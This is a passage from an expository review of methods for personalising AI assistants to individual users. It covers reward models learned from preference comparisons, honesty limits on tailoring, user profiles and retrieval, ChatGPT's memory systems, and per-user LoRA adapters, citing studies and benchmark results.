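Defenders of tailoring reply that some preferences are more stable than others. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) treats communication style and level of expertise as fairly stable, and urgency, risk tolerance and the wish for depth as dependent on the situation. It concludes that assistants need more sophisticated models of their users. The distinction is sensible, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that, for most features, what people reward varies at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. But the distinction also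 makes tailoring harder in practice, because an assistant has to learn both what each user usually wants and how that changes with the task.

### Asking users or watching them

Many assistants already let users write standing instructions, so a user who wants plain words can ask for them and the assistant doesn't have to guess. But Guan and colleagues argue that people often don't state their preferences because they are reluctant to, can't put them into words or aren't aware of them. In their example, a user with a business degree complains that an explanation of quantum computing is too theoretical, and later chooses practical travel tips over a history of Japan. When the user asks about blockchain, the assistant compares it to a shared notebook without being told to avoid theory.

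On PRISM, specific requests were the only personal information that clearly improved predictions of which answers participants would prefer. Participants' scores for abstract qualities such as creativity didn't help, and neither did personal weights inferred from their past ratings. But people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones. The researchers' software detected a request for shorter answers from only 7% of participants and a request for longer ones from 24%. It missed many indirect requests, but many users probably never make a request at all, so an assistant has to infer what they want or ask them.

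Written preferences may also last. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later and showed them what they had written about how an AI should behave. Of these, 92% agreed that it still reflected what they wanted. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people readily accept answers they believe they gave. In the experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), raters failed to notice that researchers had swapped their recorded preference for the opposite one.

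The returning participants also found methods that use what people deliberately provide, such as ratings and stated preferences, more acceptable than methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history, demographics or psychological traits. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average acceptability scores were 74 and 53 respectively.

### Private answers and shared facts

Tailoring might also divide people who now get much the same information. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues worry that assistants could repeat the problems of social media, where people see fewer views that challenge their own and overestimate how many others agree with them. An assistant's answers are harder to check than a slanted newspaper, since nobody else reads them. The evidence Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues cite comes from social media, search engines and news sites, and may not carry over to assistants.

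In PRISM, people from different backgrounds ask about the same things, which is somewhat reassuring. In 84% of the clusters of similar prompts, the participants were at least as mixed as chance would predict. But this doesn't help much if the assistant gives each group a different answer. Kirk and colleagues note that an assistant can adapt to a user's culture and still present several viewpoints. A stricter remedy would be to tailor how the assistant explains facts, but not the facts themselves.

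Guan and colleagues build something close to this into their framework. Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are universal values that set the boundaries, and the assistant satisfies personal preferences only within them. They score an answer for a user by multiplying how much the user likes each quality by how much of it the answer has, and adding up the results:

R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …

Each p runs from −1 (strong dislike) to 1 (strong liking), and each r is the answer's score on that quality, whoever is reading. As an invented example, suppose Jean's p values are 0.8 for plain words, 0.6 for reassurance and −0.4 for technical detail, and she asks whether her scan result is a problem.

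| Answer | Plain words | Reassurance | Technical detail | Score | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's a little low, so ask the clinic about your certificate | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.88 | Yes |
| A page of cardiology | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.02 | Yes |
| It's nothing to worry about | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.40 | No |

The false answer scores highest, but the honesty limit excludes it, so Jean gets the first answer. Her preference for reassurance is a matter of style unless satisfying it would keep her from learning that her result is low.

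The boundary is harder to draw when the user's values are about what is true. In the earlier example of the Christian user who asks what happens after death, Guan and colleagues list "more biblical teachings" as that user's version of honesty. An assistant can accurately tell any reader what the Bible promises, but if it states the promise as fact, it has adopted the user's belief.

Even harmless preferences can affect how accurately a model answers factual questions. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) found that adding a user's preference to the prompt changed factual performance by more than 25% in most of the models tested, and by more than 8% in steadier ones such as GPT-4.1.

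The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rulebook for its models, set the boundary partly by how clearly a user must ask for a change. The model may set aside guidelines on matters such as tone based on hints in the context or the user's history. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. Other defaults change only if the user explicitly asks. Root rules, such as those against contributing to catastrophic harm, hold whatever anyone asks. These rules belong to the developer's tier of the three-tier scheme, so OpenAI also decides which of them users can change.

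## Learning what each user prefers from comparisons

An assistant that adapts to its user within a developer's limits needs an estimate of r(x, y, u), the score for how well answer y to prompt x suits user u. Researchers usually infer it from preference comparisons, since picking the better of two answers is quick and doesn't require users to describe themselves. But *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a separate reward model would need thousands of comparisons per user, and hardly anyone will make that many to get a better assistant. Researchers therefore learn in advance, from many people, how preferences vary, which leaves only a small part to learn from each new user.

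### How far a few comparisons go

Take again the users who want either concise or detailed answers, but suppose the two types are equally common. Offered one answer of each kind, one type picks the concise answer 88% of the time and the other 12% of the time. A new user picks the concise answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this user is of the concise type is

0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 88%

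If the user picks the concise answer again, the probability rises to 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²), or 98%. If the user picks the other answer the second time, the estimate returns to 50%, which happens with 21% of users. Still, a handful of comparisons is enough to identify nearly every user's type, provided the system already has a model of the two types and how each chooses.

Real users differ in more than one respect. Ten independent either-or tastes make 1,024 types of user. With one comparison per taste, the best guess is right about all ten only 28% of the time (0.88¹⁰). With two agreeing comparisons per taste, it is right about all ten 83% of the time, but that takes at least 20 comparisons, and more if any two choices disagree.

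Two answers also tend to differ in several ways at once. If they differ on all ten tastes and each taste matters equally, a user's choice agrees with any one taste only 62% of the time, because the other nine affect it too. At that rate, it takes about 33 comparisons to be 98% sure of one taste, although the same comparisons also provide information about the others.

Personalisation from a few comparisons depends on preferences being correlated. If people who like short answers also tend to like plain formatting and few caveats, one number can represent all three preferences.

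### Preferences named in advance

A developer can reduce what there is to learn by fixing the dimensions of taste beforehand. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, train one model for each preference, such as concise answers or friendly ones, and merge the models for a particular user:

θ(user) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …

Here θ₁ stands for all the weights of the model trained for the first preference, and the shares w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. With ten either-or preferences, a developer can train only 20 models and assemble any of the 1,024 combinations from them, instead of training a separate model for each. Jang and colleagues describe the number of models as growing linearly with the number of preferences instead of exponentially.

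The method learns nothing from a new user's comparisons. Someone has to state which preferences apply, and there is no model for a preference that nobody listed.

Researchers can also derive the groups from the data. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) studied 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They sorted the people into two clusters and trained a reward model for each. The cluster models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for one shared model. All three are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the result provides little evidence about whether the clusters are real.

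### A hidden variable for each user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, do without a list of preferences or groups. They assume that each user has some hidden context, z, a short list of numbers that nobody observes. An encoder network takes several of the user's comparisons and returns a probability distribution over z, which consists of a best guess and a spread around it. A reward model then takes an answer together with z. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same except that both rewards now depend on z:

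P(A preferred to B | z) = sigmoid(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

Training has to fit both networks without ever seeing the true z. Calculating the probability of the recorded choices exactly would mean averaging over every possible z, which isn't feasible, so training maximises a quantity that is never higher than the logarithm of that probability:

E[log P(choice | z)] − KL(q(z | the user's comparisons) ‖ p(z))

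Here q is the encoder's distribution for this user, and p(z) is a general distribution for all users. The expectation E is high when values of z drawn from q predict the user's choices well. The KL term measures how far q departs from p(z), so subtracting it discourages the encoder from being more specific about a user than the comparisons justify. After training, the encoder processes a new user's comparisons in a single pass, without any change to the weights.

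The evidence comes from invented users. Poddar and colleagues took a dataset that scores answers on several qualities and created one user who always picks the more helpful answer and another who always picks the more honest one. They then removed the pairs on which the two agreed. A shared reward model can't do better than chance on the remaining pairs, and it scored 49.8%. The new method scored 74.8% with the small model GPT-2 and 76.4% with Llama 2 7B. With four invented users, who sometimes agreed, the gap was smaller: the new method scored 61.5% and the shared model 53.5%.

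Others have found the method harder to get working. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the two-user benchmark with small recent models and got about 50%. One possible reason is posterior collapse, in which the encoder returns nearly the same distribution for every user. The training objective allows this because the KL penalty is zero if q always equals p(z). *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) links the collapse to sparse feedback and to inferring each user in isolation.

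There is also a problem with the scale of the rewards, because choices show so little about how strongly someone prefers an answer. Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards had vastly different scales for different values of z. When one policy then trains on everybody's rewards, the users with the biggest numbers can dominate. Their remedy replaces each reward with the average probability that the answer beats other answers in the data:

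scaled r(A, z) = average over B of P(A preferred to B | z)

This lies between 0 and 1 for every user. The drawback is that someone who cares enormously about a quality may count for little more than someone who cares a lot.

### A weighted sum of shared reward functions

A simpler model of the user is a set of weights:

r(x, y, u) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

The functions φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the same for everybody, and only the weights w_u differ between users. Guan and colleagues score answers with a sum of the same form, but they name the qualities, whereas here training finds the functions that best explain the comparisons of many users. For a new user, the system keeps the functions fixed and fits only the weights.

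The idea comes from recommender systems, which predict how someone would rate a film they haven't seen by assuming that a few underlying tastes explain most ratings. Nobody can list every possible answer to every prompt the way a film service can list its films, so *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with functions that score answers. The method, also called LoRe, starts from an existing reward model that turns each prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers, and learns how to convert those numbers into a few scores.

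LoRe was tested on three datasets. In PersonalLLM, each invented user is a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models. LoRe predicted 93.8% of choices for the most varied of these users, compared with 86.4% for a shared reward, using only nine comparisons from each new user. But the invented users have exactly the structure that LoRe assumes, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. For 40 real people who compared Reddit summaries, the figures were 65.6% and 60.0%. On PRISM they were 71.0% and 62.5%, even though LoRe had fewer than four comparisons per person. The PRISM gain would be remarkable, but later studies haven't reproduced it.

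Shenfeld and colleagues use the same sum in a method called PReF. Training it is difficult because only the product of weights and functions affects the predictions. Doubling one and halving the other leaves the predictions unchanged, so training can drift towards extreme values or get stuck in a poor solution. Their software starts with a standard decomposition of the table of who chose what (the singular value decomposition), then penalises large weights. Both steps made the results noticeably more stable.

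That table is useful only if several people have judged the same pairs of answers. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so their judgements don't overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had language models play users and supply 50 judgements per prompt. These simulated users preferred PReF's answers to untailored ones 76.7% of the time after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. Answers based on the instructions participants had written won only 61.9% of the time. This seems to conflict with the real PRISM ratings, where participants' specific requests were the most useful personal information. Simulated users may well be more consistent than the people they simulate, and so easier to learn from.

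More functions can describe finer differences between users, but they also require estimating more weights from the same few comparisons. With 40 comparisons per user, PReF gained little from more than six functions.

Both methods treat a set of weights estimated from three comparisons as being as certain as one estimated from 300. Lee and colleagues represent each user by a distribution instead. Each comparison yields a bell curve in a shared space, and their software combines the curves by giving more influence to narrow ones. Four equally informative comparisons halve the spread that one would leave. Each shared reward function also has a position and a spread in that space, and the user's weight on it depends on how closely the two match. A further correction applies when the functions that matter to a user disagree about a pair of answers:

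P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(μ / √(1 + πσ²/8))

Here μ is the weighted average of the reward gaps and σ measures how much the gap varies between the functions. If μ is 2 and every function gives the same gap, the probability is 88%, as before. If μ is still 2 but σ is 3, the probability drops to 72%.

On PRISM, this method correctly predicted 61.8% of choices, compared with 60.1% for a shared reward. Its probability estimates improved more clearly and were off by an average of 2.7 percentage points instead of 8.4. Once the language model has processed the comparisons, the method estimates a user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, compared with about 80 to 115 milliseconds for methods that fit the weights by repeated adjustment.

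### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A comparison gives no information about a user's type if every type would make the same choice. In another dataset by Poddar and colleagues, two invented users rank four kinds of pet. They agree on the best and the worst but disagree about the two in the middle, so only a comparison of the middle two can tell the users apart. The researchers therefore choose the questions whose answers should give the most information about z. In simulated robot tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many questions. They suggest that the approach could also work for language models, but they tried it only on the robots.

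Shenfeld and colleagues did build it for language models. They score each possible pair of answers by how uncertain the user's choice still is:

uncertainty = √(dᵀH⁻¹d), where d = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)

The matrix H accumulates the differences that earlier questions have tested. Suppose Jean Pollard has answered several questions comparing short answers with long ones, and H now has the value 4 for length and 1 for formality. A pair that differs by 1 in length has an uncertainty of √(1/4), or 0.5, and a pair that differs by 1 in formality has an uncertainty of 1. The next question should therefore keep the length the same and vary the formality. The software has the language model write two answers that differ this way, instead of searching a dataset for such a pair.

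With questions chosen like this, 15 comparisons gave predictions as good as those from more than 40 random ones. The users were again simulated, so they never got bored or misread an answer. A choice between two answers gives at most one bit of information, so telling 1,024 equally likely types apart takes at least ten comparisons, however well the questions are chosen and even if users never make a mistake.

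### A better place to start

When a user has made only four comparisons, the weights that fit them best often fit only their noise. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, try to avoid this with meta-learning, which means training a system to be easy to adapt. Their reward is a weighted sum of two functions shared by all users. During training, they split each user's comparisons into a small part for adapting and a large part for checking. The software starts with the same weights for everybody, adjusts them once to fit the small part, and measures how well the adjusted weights predict the large part. It then changes the starting weights and the shared functions to make the next adjustment work better. Users whose choices it predicts badly count for more in this step.

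Suppose one shared function has come to score plain language and the other thoroughness, and both starting weights are 0.5. Jean picks a plain answer over a thorough one. The plain answer scores 2 higher on plain language and 1 lower on thoroughness, so its reward is higher by 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which gives her choice a probability of 62%. The adjustment changes each weight by

step size × (1 − 0.62) × difference in score

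With a step size of 0.5, her weights become 0.88 for plain language and 0.31 for thoroughness, and the probability that she makes the same choice is now 81%. If her starting weights had strongly favoured thoroughness, she would have needed to make several such choices to reach the same result.

Cai and colleagues also compared most of the earlier methods on real people, as Lee and colleagues did. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted PRISM participants' choices. The studies used different underlying models, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

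| Method | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 62.5% | 64.4% | 60.1% |
| Hidden variable | 61.4% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| Meta-learning | not tested | 64.9% | not tested |
| Weighted sum with uncertainty | not tested | not tested | 61.8% |

LoRe's 8.5-point lead disappears in both later studies, where it does no better than a shared reward that ignores who the user is. Meta-learning gains half a point over the shared reward. Cai and colleagues report a best result of 65.3%, but that version builds on a newer reward model than the shared reward does. On the Reddit summaries, where each person supplied at least 50 comparisons, meta-learning gains about one point when both methods use the same underlying model.

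These small gains fit the earlier evidence from PRISM. The same kinds of methods gain 5 to 25 points on invented users, so either real users differ less than invented ones, or a few comparisons in an uncontrolled conversation don't reveal how real users differ.

Averages also hide how poorly a method works for some users. For the 10% of PRISM participants it predicted least well, meta-learning was right 38% of the time, worse than random guessing. Part of this is bad luck, because the lowest scores in any group will be very low when each person has few test comparisons. The rest may come from users whose preferences conflict with the majority's, and these users have the most to gain from a personal reward.

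### Whether it is enough to put comparisons in the prompt

Wang and colleagues argue that adding a user's past comparisons to a reward model's prompt isn't enough for the model to infer the user's taste. They trained reward models with these comparisons in the prompt, then swapped the labels so that every answer the user had chosen appeared as rejected and vice versa. The swapped history describes someone with the opposite tastes, yet 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same.

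The models did use the examples. On the two-user benchmark, including them raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new comparisons was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before, instead of which answers the user had preferred.

Their alternative is test-time training, which changes a few of the model's weights for each user while it processes that user's comparisons. After each comparison, the software updates a table of weights W:

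W ← W + η v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

The lists of numbers k⁺ and k⁻ represent the chosen and rejected answers inside the model, v points in the direction that the model associates with high rewards, and η sets the size of the step. When the model later scores a new answer with representation k, the update changes its reward in proportion to (k⁺ − k⁻) · k. The reward goes up if the new answer resembles those the user chose and down if it resembles those they rejected. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of this change, so the update always preserves which answer the user preferred. In practice, swapping the labels changed 78% of correct predictions.

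This method was right 75.4% of the time on the two-user benchmark, compared with 69.6% for meta-learning and 53.3% for putting the comparisons in the prompt. It was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as using the prompt, because the model doesn't have to process the whole history each time it scores an answer. However, all three of the study's benchmarks use simulated users, and the models had only 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. A much larger model might keep better track of which answer the user chose.

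### A persona written from comparisons

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, turn comparisons into words to address the problem that comparisons don't show why someone chose an answer. A user who picks a short, friendly and accurate answer may have chosen it for any of those three qualities.

The method has three steps. First, a language model looks at some of the user's comparisons, guesses which answer the user chose and explains why. The software discards explanations that led to a wrong guess. It repeats this ten times with different selections of comparisons and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the user's other comparisons. Second, the model writes a persona based on these explanations. Third, the model goes through the comparisons again with the persona in its prompt, and the software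 picks the examples that help most. The persona and the examples then form the prompt for a model that predicts which of two new answers the user would prefer.

Ryan and colleagues tested this on users of Chatbot Arena and PRISM, after removing comparisons on which several automated judges agreed. With Llama 3.3 70B, the full prompt raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM. The examples seem to account for this improvement. Without the persona, they gave 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and 57.8% on PRISM, while the persona without examples gave no improvement on either. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, however, the persona alone raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena by about four points.

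Examples in the prompt helped the 70-billion-parameter model but not one with 3 billion, so the failure that Wang and colleagues found may be partly due to the limits of small models. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points with each additional comparison, up to the 15 that the researchers tried.

A shared reward model trained on thousands of other people's comparisons still did better than any of these prompts, scoring 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM. Adding personas to it improved its scores by less than one point, well within the margin of error. The prompts are therefore most useful when a developer has no such comparison data.

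People can read a persona, unlike a list of weights, and a developer can give the same text to a different model. It is less clear that a persona describes the right person. PRISM participants had written down what they wanted from an AI, and an automated judge compared these statements with the personas. The judge found a strong match for 56% of the personas written by the largest model, but also for about 46% when it compared each persona with the statement of another participant chosen at random. Many of the personas are presumably general enough to fit almost anyone.

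### From a reward to an answer

A reward model for Jean only scores answers, so the assistant still needs a way to produce answers that score well. The simplest is best-of-N sampling, in which the assistant writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and Jean sees the one with the highest score. If 30% of the assistant's answers to a question are in plain language, a sample of eight contains at least one plain answer 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸). If only 1% are, the chance falls to 8%, so this method can't do much for a user who prefers answers the assistant rarely writes. It also multiplies the computation for every answer by N. Picking the highest score also favours answers that the reward model overrates, which is a concern when the model predicts only about 65% of a user's choices.

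Developers can instead apply the reward while the assistant is writing. Xie and colleagues describe methods that raise the probability of tokens that lead towards a higher score. The assistant then doesn't have to write several complete answers, but evaluating the reward during writing still slows it down.

The alternative is to train a single policy that takes z as an extra input, as Poddar and colleagues do. During training, they draw values of z at random and score the policy's actions with the reward for that z, so the policy learns to behave differently for different users. When a new user arrives, the encoder estimates z from their comparisons and the policy can use it immediately, without further training. In one of the simulated tasks, a robot has to put a bowl in whichever of five places its user prefers. The language experiments tested only the prediction of users' choices.

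Bose and colleagues recommend a third route, which uses weighted sums. A developer trains one language model for each shared reward function, then combines the models using the new user's weights. *Personalized Soups* combines models in much the same way, but here the weights come from the user's comparisons. The result is only an approximation, because averaging two models isn't the same as training one model on the average of their rewards.

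Tailored answers are harder to test than predictions, because people in a stored dataset can't judge an answer that didn't exist when they took part. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore recruited 28 volunteers. Each volunteer first compared 15 pairs of answers, and PReF learned their weights from these choices. They then compared 15 more pairs, each with one answer from GPT-4o and one version tailored to them. The volunteers didn't know that the purpose had changed. They preferred the tailored answer 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

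That is a substantial gain from 15 clicks, on top of a model that OpenAI had already trained to please people in general. But the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from personal taste. If nearly all the volunteers liked more detail than GPT-4o gives by default, PReF would have learned the same preference separately for each of the 28, and a single improved default would have pleased them just as well. Showing each volunteer some answers tailored to another volunteer would have distinguished personal tastes from shared ones.

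## User profiles, memory and separate weights for each user

Comparisons are a slow way to learn something that a user can state. Suppose Jean Pollard tells her assistant in March that she is eating low-salt food until a check-up in June. The assistant can act on this without a reward model, but it has to record the fact, find it when she asks about cooking, use it in the answer, and stop using it after the check-up.

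Most assistants handle this with a user profile, which is stored information about the user that the assistant consults when it answers. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models*, write the general scheme roughly like this:

answer = model(q ⊕ φ(C))

Here q is the question, C is everything the system holds about the user, φ selects or condenses the useful part, and ⊕ combines that part with the question, usually by putting both in the prompt. For Jean, C might be two years of conversations and φ(C) a single line about salt. The other approach is to give Jean some model weights of her own.

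### Searching a user's past texts

*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of whether a user's past texts help a model with new tasks. In three of its seven tasks, the model picks an answer: which of two papers an author cited, which of 15 tags a user gave a film, or how many stars a reviewer gave a product. In the other four, it writes a news headline, the title of a scholarly paper or the subject line of an email, or rewords a tweet in the user's style.

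For each task, the software turns the input into a search query, ranks the user's past texts against it and puts the few that rank highest into the prompt. Salemi and colleagues also tried a variant called fusion-in-decoder, in which the model processes each retrieved text separately and combines them only when it generates its output. This avoids the limit on prompt length but requires a model trained to work this way.

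*Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (2023) used a model that could take in only 512 tokens, or less than a page. The paper therefore used a second model to summarise each user's history in advance, and added this summary to the retrieved texts. A summary can capture a habit that no single text reveals, such as never giving five stars in a review, but it can also leave out a detail that matters later.

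Retrieval can also miss relevant messages. The search method in that study, BM25, looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. If Jean asks "What can I cook tonight?", BM25 misses her message "I'm on low salt until June" because the two share no words. A search that compares meanings, like the relevance score in Smallville, is more likely to find it, but may rank her old message about loving lasagne higher.

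*Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) therefore trains the retriever on how good the model's output is when a given text is in the prompt, rather than on how similar that text is to the question. In principle, the retriever could learn that notes about diet help with questions about dinner. The methods improved on the best earlier results in six of LaMP's seven tasks, and the best method gained 5.5% on average.

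Current models can read far more than 512 tokens, so a developer could put all of a user's texts in the prompt. But the assistant would then process all of them for every answer, and Liu and colleagues list irrelevant material as a weakness even of retrieval, which selects only a few texts. *Less Is Personal* (2026) instead looks for the smallest profile sufficient for the task. It still uses LaMP, but with the recent model Qwen3.5-9B.

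LaMP's longevity is slightly odd because, by the criterion used so far, it is closer to a test of simulation than of tailoring. A generated headline scores well if it shares many words with the one the journalist wrote. For a journalist who wants a draft in their own style, simulation and tailoring are nearly the same. But a headline that the journalist would have preferred to their own scores poorly if its wording differs.

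### Estimating preferences first

*From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trains models on preferences directly. It defines a set of psychological and behavioural dimensions along which users differ, and uses them to build AlignX, a dataset of more than 1.3 million examples of personal preferences. A model can then read information about a user and answer straight away (in-context alignment), or first estimate the user's preferences and then write an answer to fit the estimate (preference-bridged alignment).

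Li and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 17.06% over existing methods on four benchmarks. They also report that the models work well with limited data about a user. The extra step in preference-bridged alignment lets a developer correct individual errors. If the estimate of Jean's preference for technical detail is too high, the developer can change only that value. However, a method that converted everything about a user into positions on psychological scales would probably lose facts such as a salt restriction that ends in June, so an assistant would still need to store those facts separately.

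### What ChatGPT remembers

ChatGPT has had three memory systems, all described in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, and each would have handled Jean's diet differently. The April 2024 system, saved memories, kept a list of separate facts and relied on strong cues to add new ones. If Jean had said "remember that I'm on low salt until June", ChatGPT would have added it to the list. If she had only mentioned it while asking about soup, ChatGPT might well not have saved it. Once on the list, the fact would still have been there in July unless she had removed it. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* adds that saved memories could contradict one another.

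In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that it calls dreaming. It writes memories from past conversations without the user having to ask, so even a passing remark could now become a memory. OpenAI considered this first version too weak to use on its own, so it also kept the list of saved memories.

The June 2026 version, which became the main system, also revises memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip, and ChatGPT goes back to recommending restaurants near the user's home. It could change the memory of Jean's diet to the past tense in the same way, but her check-up might be postponed, or her doctor might tell her to continue the diet. The date alone doesn't show whether the restriction has ended, so a careful assistant would ask her.

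OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries useful context into later conversations, follows preferences and constraints, and stays current. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the success rate for recalling facts rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% with the 2025 system and 82.8% with the new one. The rate for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the rate for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

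These improvements are large, but OpenAI designed and scored the tests itself. ChatGPT still fails on about one in four prompts where the passage of time changes the right answer. The recall test also uses only prompts that require a remembered fact, so it can't measure how often ChatGPT brings up a user's diet when the user hasn't asked about it.

The benefit of memory is easiest to see with facts that are tedious to repeat. One of OpenAI's examples is a photographer who asks what to buy to make automatic flash work underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a shopping checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it already has details of the user's camera, housing and two kinds of flash, so it recommends a specific trigger and warns that no single trigger is likely to work with both flashes. The answer is better because ChatGPT has more information about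 the problem, and personal taste has little to do with it.

Dreaming also took too much computing power at first to offer to free users. OpenAI began offering it to them only after cutting the computing power needed to about a fifth of the original amount.

### Seeing and deleting a memory

Users can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them, or read and correct a summary. But OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary may omit details, including some that are "less relevant" or "unsuitable for the summary". ChatGPT may also list the sources of a personalised answer below it, such as an earlier chat or an email, but that list can be incomplete too.

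The old list had the advantage that users could check it item by item. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that a user can spot and delete a wrong fact in seconds, whereas a wrong inference by the system is much harder to notice and may affect every later answer. One user in the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* had used the list to configure ChatGPT and called it a big reason for staying with ChatGPT over rivals such as Claude. Users can switch back to the list where that option is available.

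Deleting something takes more steps than correcting it. If Jean selects "Don't mention this again" next to her diet, ChatGPT will refer to it less, but the original conversation remains. To remove the fact completely, she has to delete it from the summary and the saved memories, delete every chat and file that mentions it, and disconnect her email if the clinic's letter is there. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. She could also have asked in a temporary chat, which doesn't create memories.

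OpenAI is more careful with institutions. In its product for healthcare organisations, the improved memory is off by default, and OpenAI tells staff on its help page not to enter protected health information when they use it. The memory is not off by default in Jean's personal account, although her scan result is just as sensitive there.

Claude and Google's Gemini can also carry information from one conversation to the next. Since a profile is ordinary text, a user can ask one assistant to write it out, then paste it into another. The copy will lack anything the first assistant leaves out, which matters more now that ChatGPT infers so much in the background.

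### An adapter for each user

Liu and colleagues argue that prompts personalise a model less deeply than training does. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) proposes the most direct form of training, one adapter per user (OPPU). All users share the main model, and the developer trains a LoRA adapter on each user's history to make what that user wrote or chose in the past more probable. When a user asks a question, the software adds their adapter to the shared model and removes it afterwards.

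An adapter is a poor way to store Jean's dietary restriction. A single remark is very little to train on, and months of her messages would mostly teach the adapter how she writes. Even if it did learn the restriction, nobody could find the weights responsible, and in June the developer would have to retrain the adapter on a history without the remark. Adapters are better suited to writing style, because people find their own style hard to describe and an adapter can learn it from examples. A developer can use both methods, since OPPU also works with retrieved texts or a written profile in the prompt.

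Liu and colleagues call separate adapters expensive in both storage and computation. How expensive depends on the size of the adapter, so take a model with 70 billion weights in 80 layers, and put adapters on two tables per layer. With the dimensions used earlier, each table needs 128,000 extra numbers:

80 × 2 × 128,000 = about 20.5 million numbers per user

At two bytes per number, that is 41 megabytes.

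| Stored for each user | Size per user | Size for a million users |
|---|---|---|
| A text profile of 1,000 words | 6 kilobytes | 6 gigabytes |
| An adapter | 41 megabytes | 41 terabytes |
| A full copy of the model | 140 gigabytes | 140,000 terabytes |

If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, the adapters for all million users cost about $820 a month. Adapters eight times as large would still cost less than one cent per user a month. Storage cost is therefore a weak objection to adapters, at least at this scale, although it rules out storing a full copy of the model for each user.

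Computation is the bigger expense. If training one adapter on a modest history takes a minute on one chip, which is a guess, then updating a million users' adapters daily would keep nearly 700 chips busy around the clock. The software also has to fetch the right adapter before each answer, and a chip with 40 gigabytes of spare memory can hold fewer than a thousand at once.

### Sharing or generating adapters

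Several methods try to avoid a separate training run for each user. One is PER-PCS, which *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) describes as an extension of OPPU. It cuts existing users' adapters into pieces, keeps the pieces in a common pool, and assembles a new user's adapter from them. According to Liu and colleagues, this requires no further training for the new user. Sharing pieces complicates deletion, because a piece that came from one person's history may end up in many other people's adapters.

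Since 2025, researchers have also worked on hypernetworks, which are networks that take a user's profile and generate the adapter's tables B and A. Developers train a hypernetwork on many users. For each user, it produces an adapter, the shared model uses that adapter to predict what the user wrote or preferred, and training adjusts the hypernetwork, not the adapter, to reduce the errors. Generating an adapter for a new user then takes one pass through the hypernetwork and no training run.

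The hypernetwork resembles the encoder that estimates a hidden variable z from a user's comparisons, except that it outputs millions of weights instead of a short list of numbers. It would deal with Jean's diet better than OPPU does, because she could change a line in her profile and get a new adapter within moments. The company wouldn't have to store the old one. But the adapter can contain only what the profile contains, so much of the advantage of learning a style from examples is lost unless the examples are part of the input. The hypernetwork may also produce adapters that are wrong in ways that are hard to detect for users unlike those in its training data.

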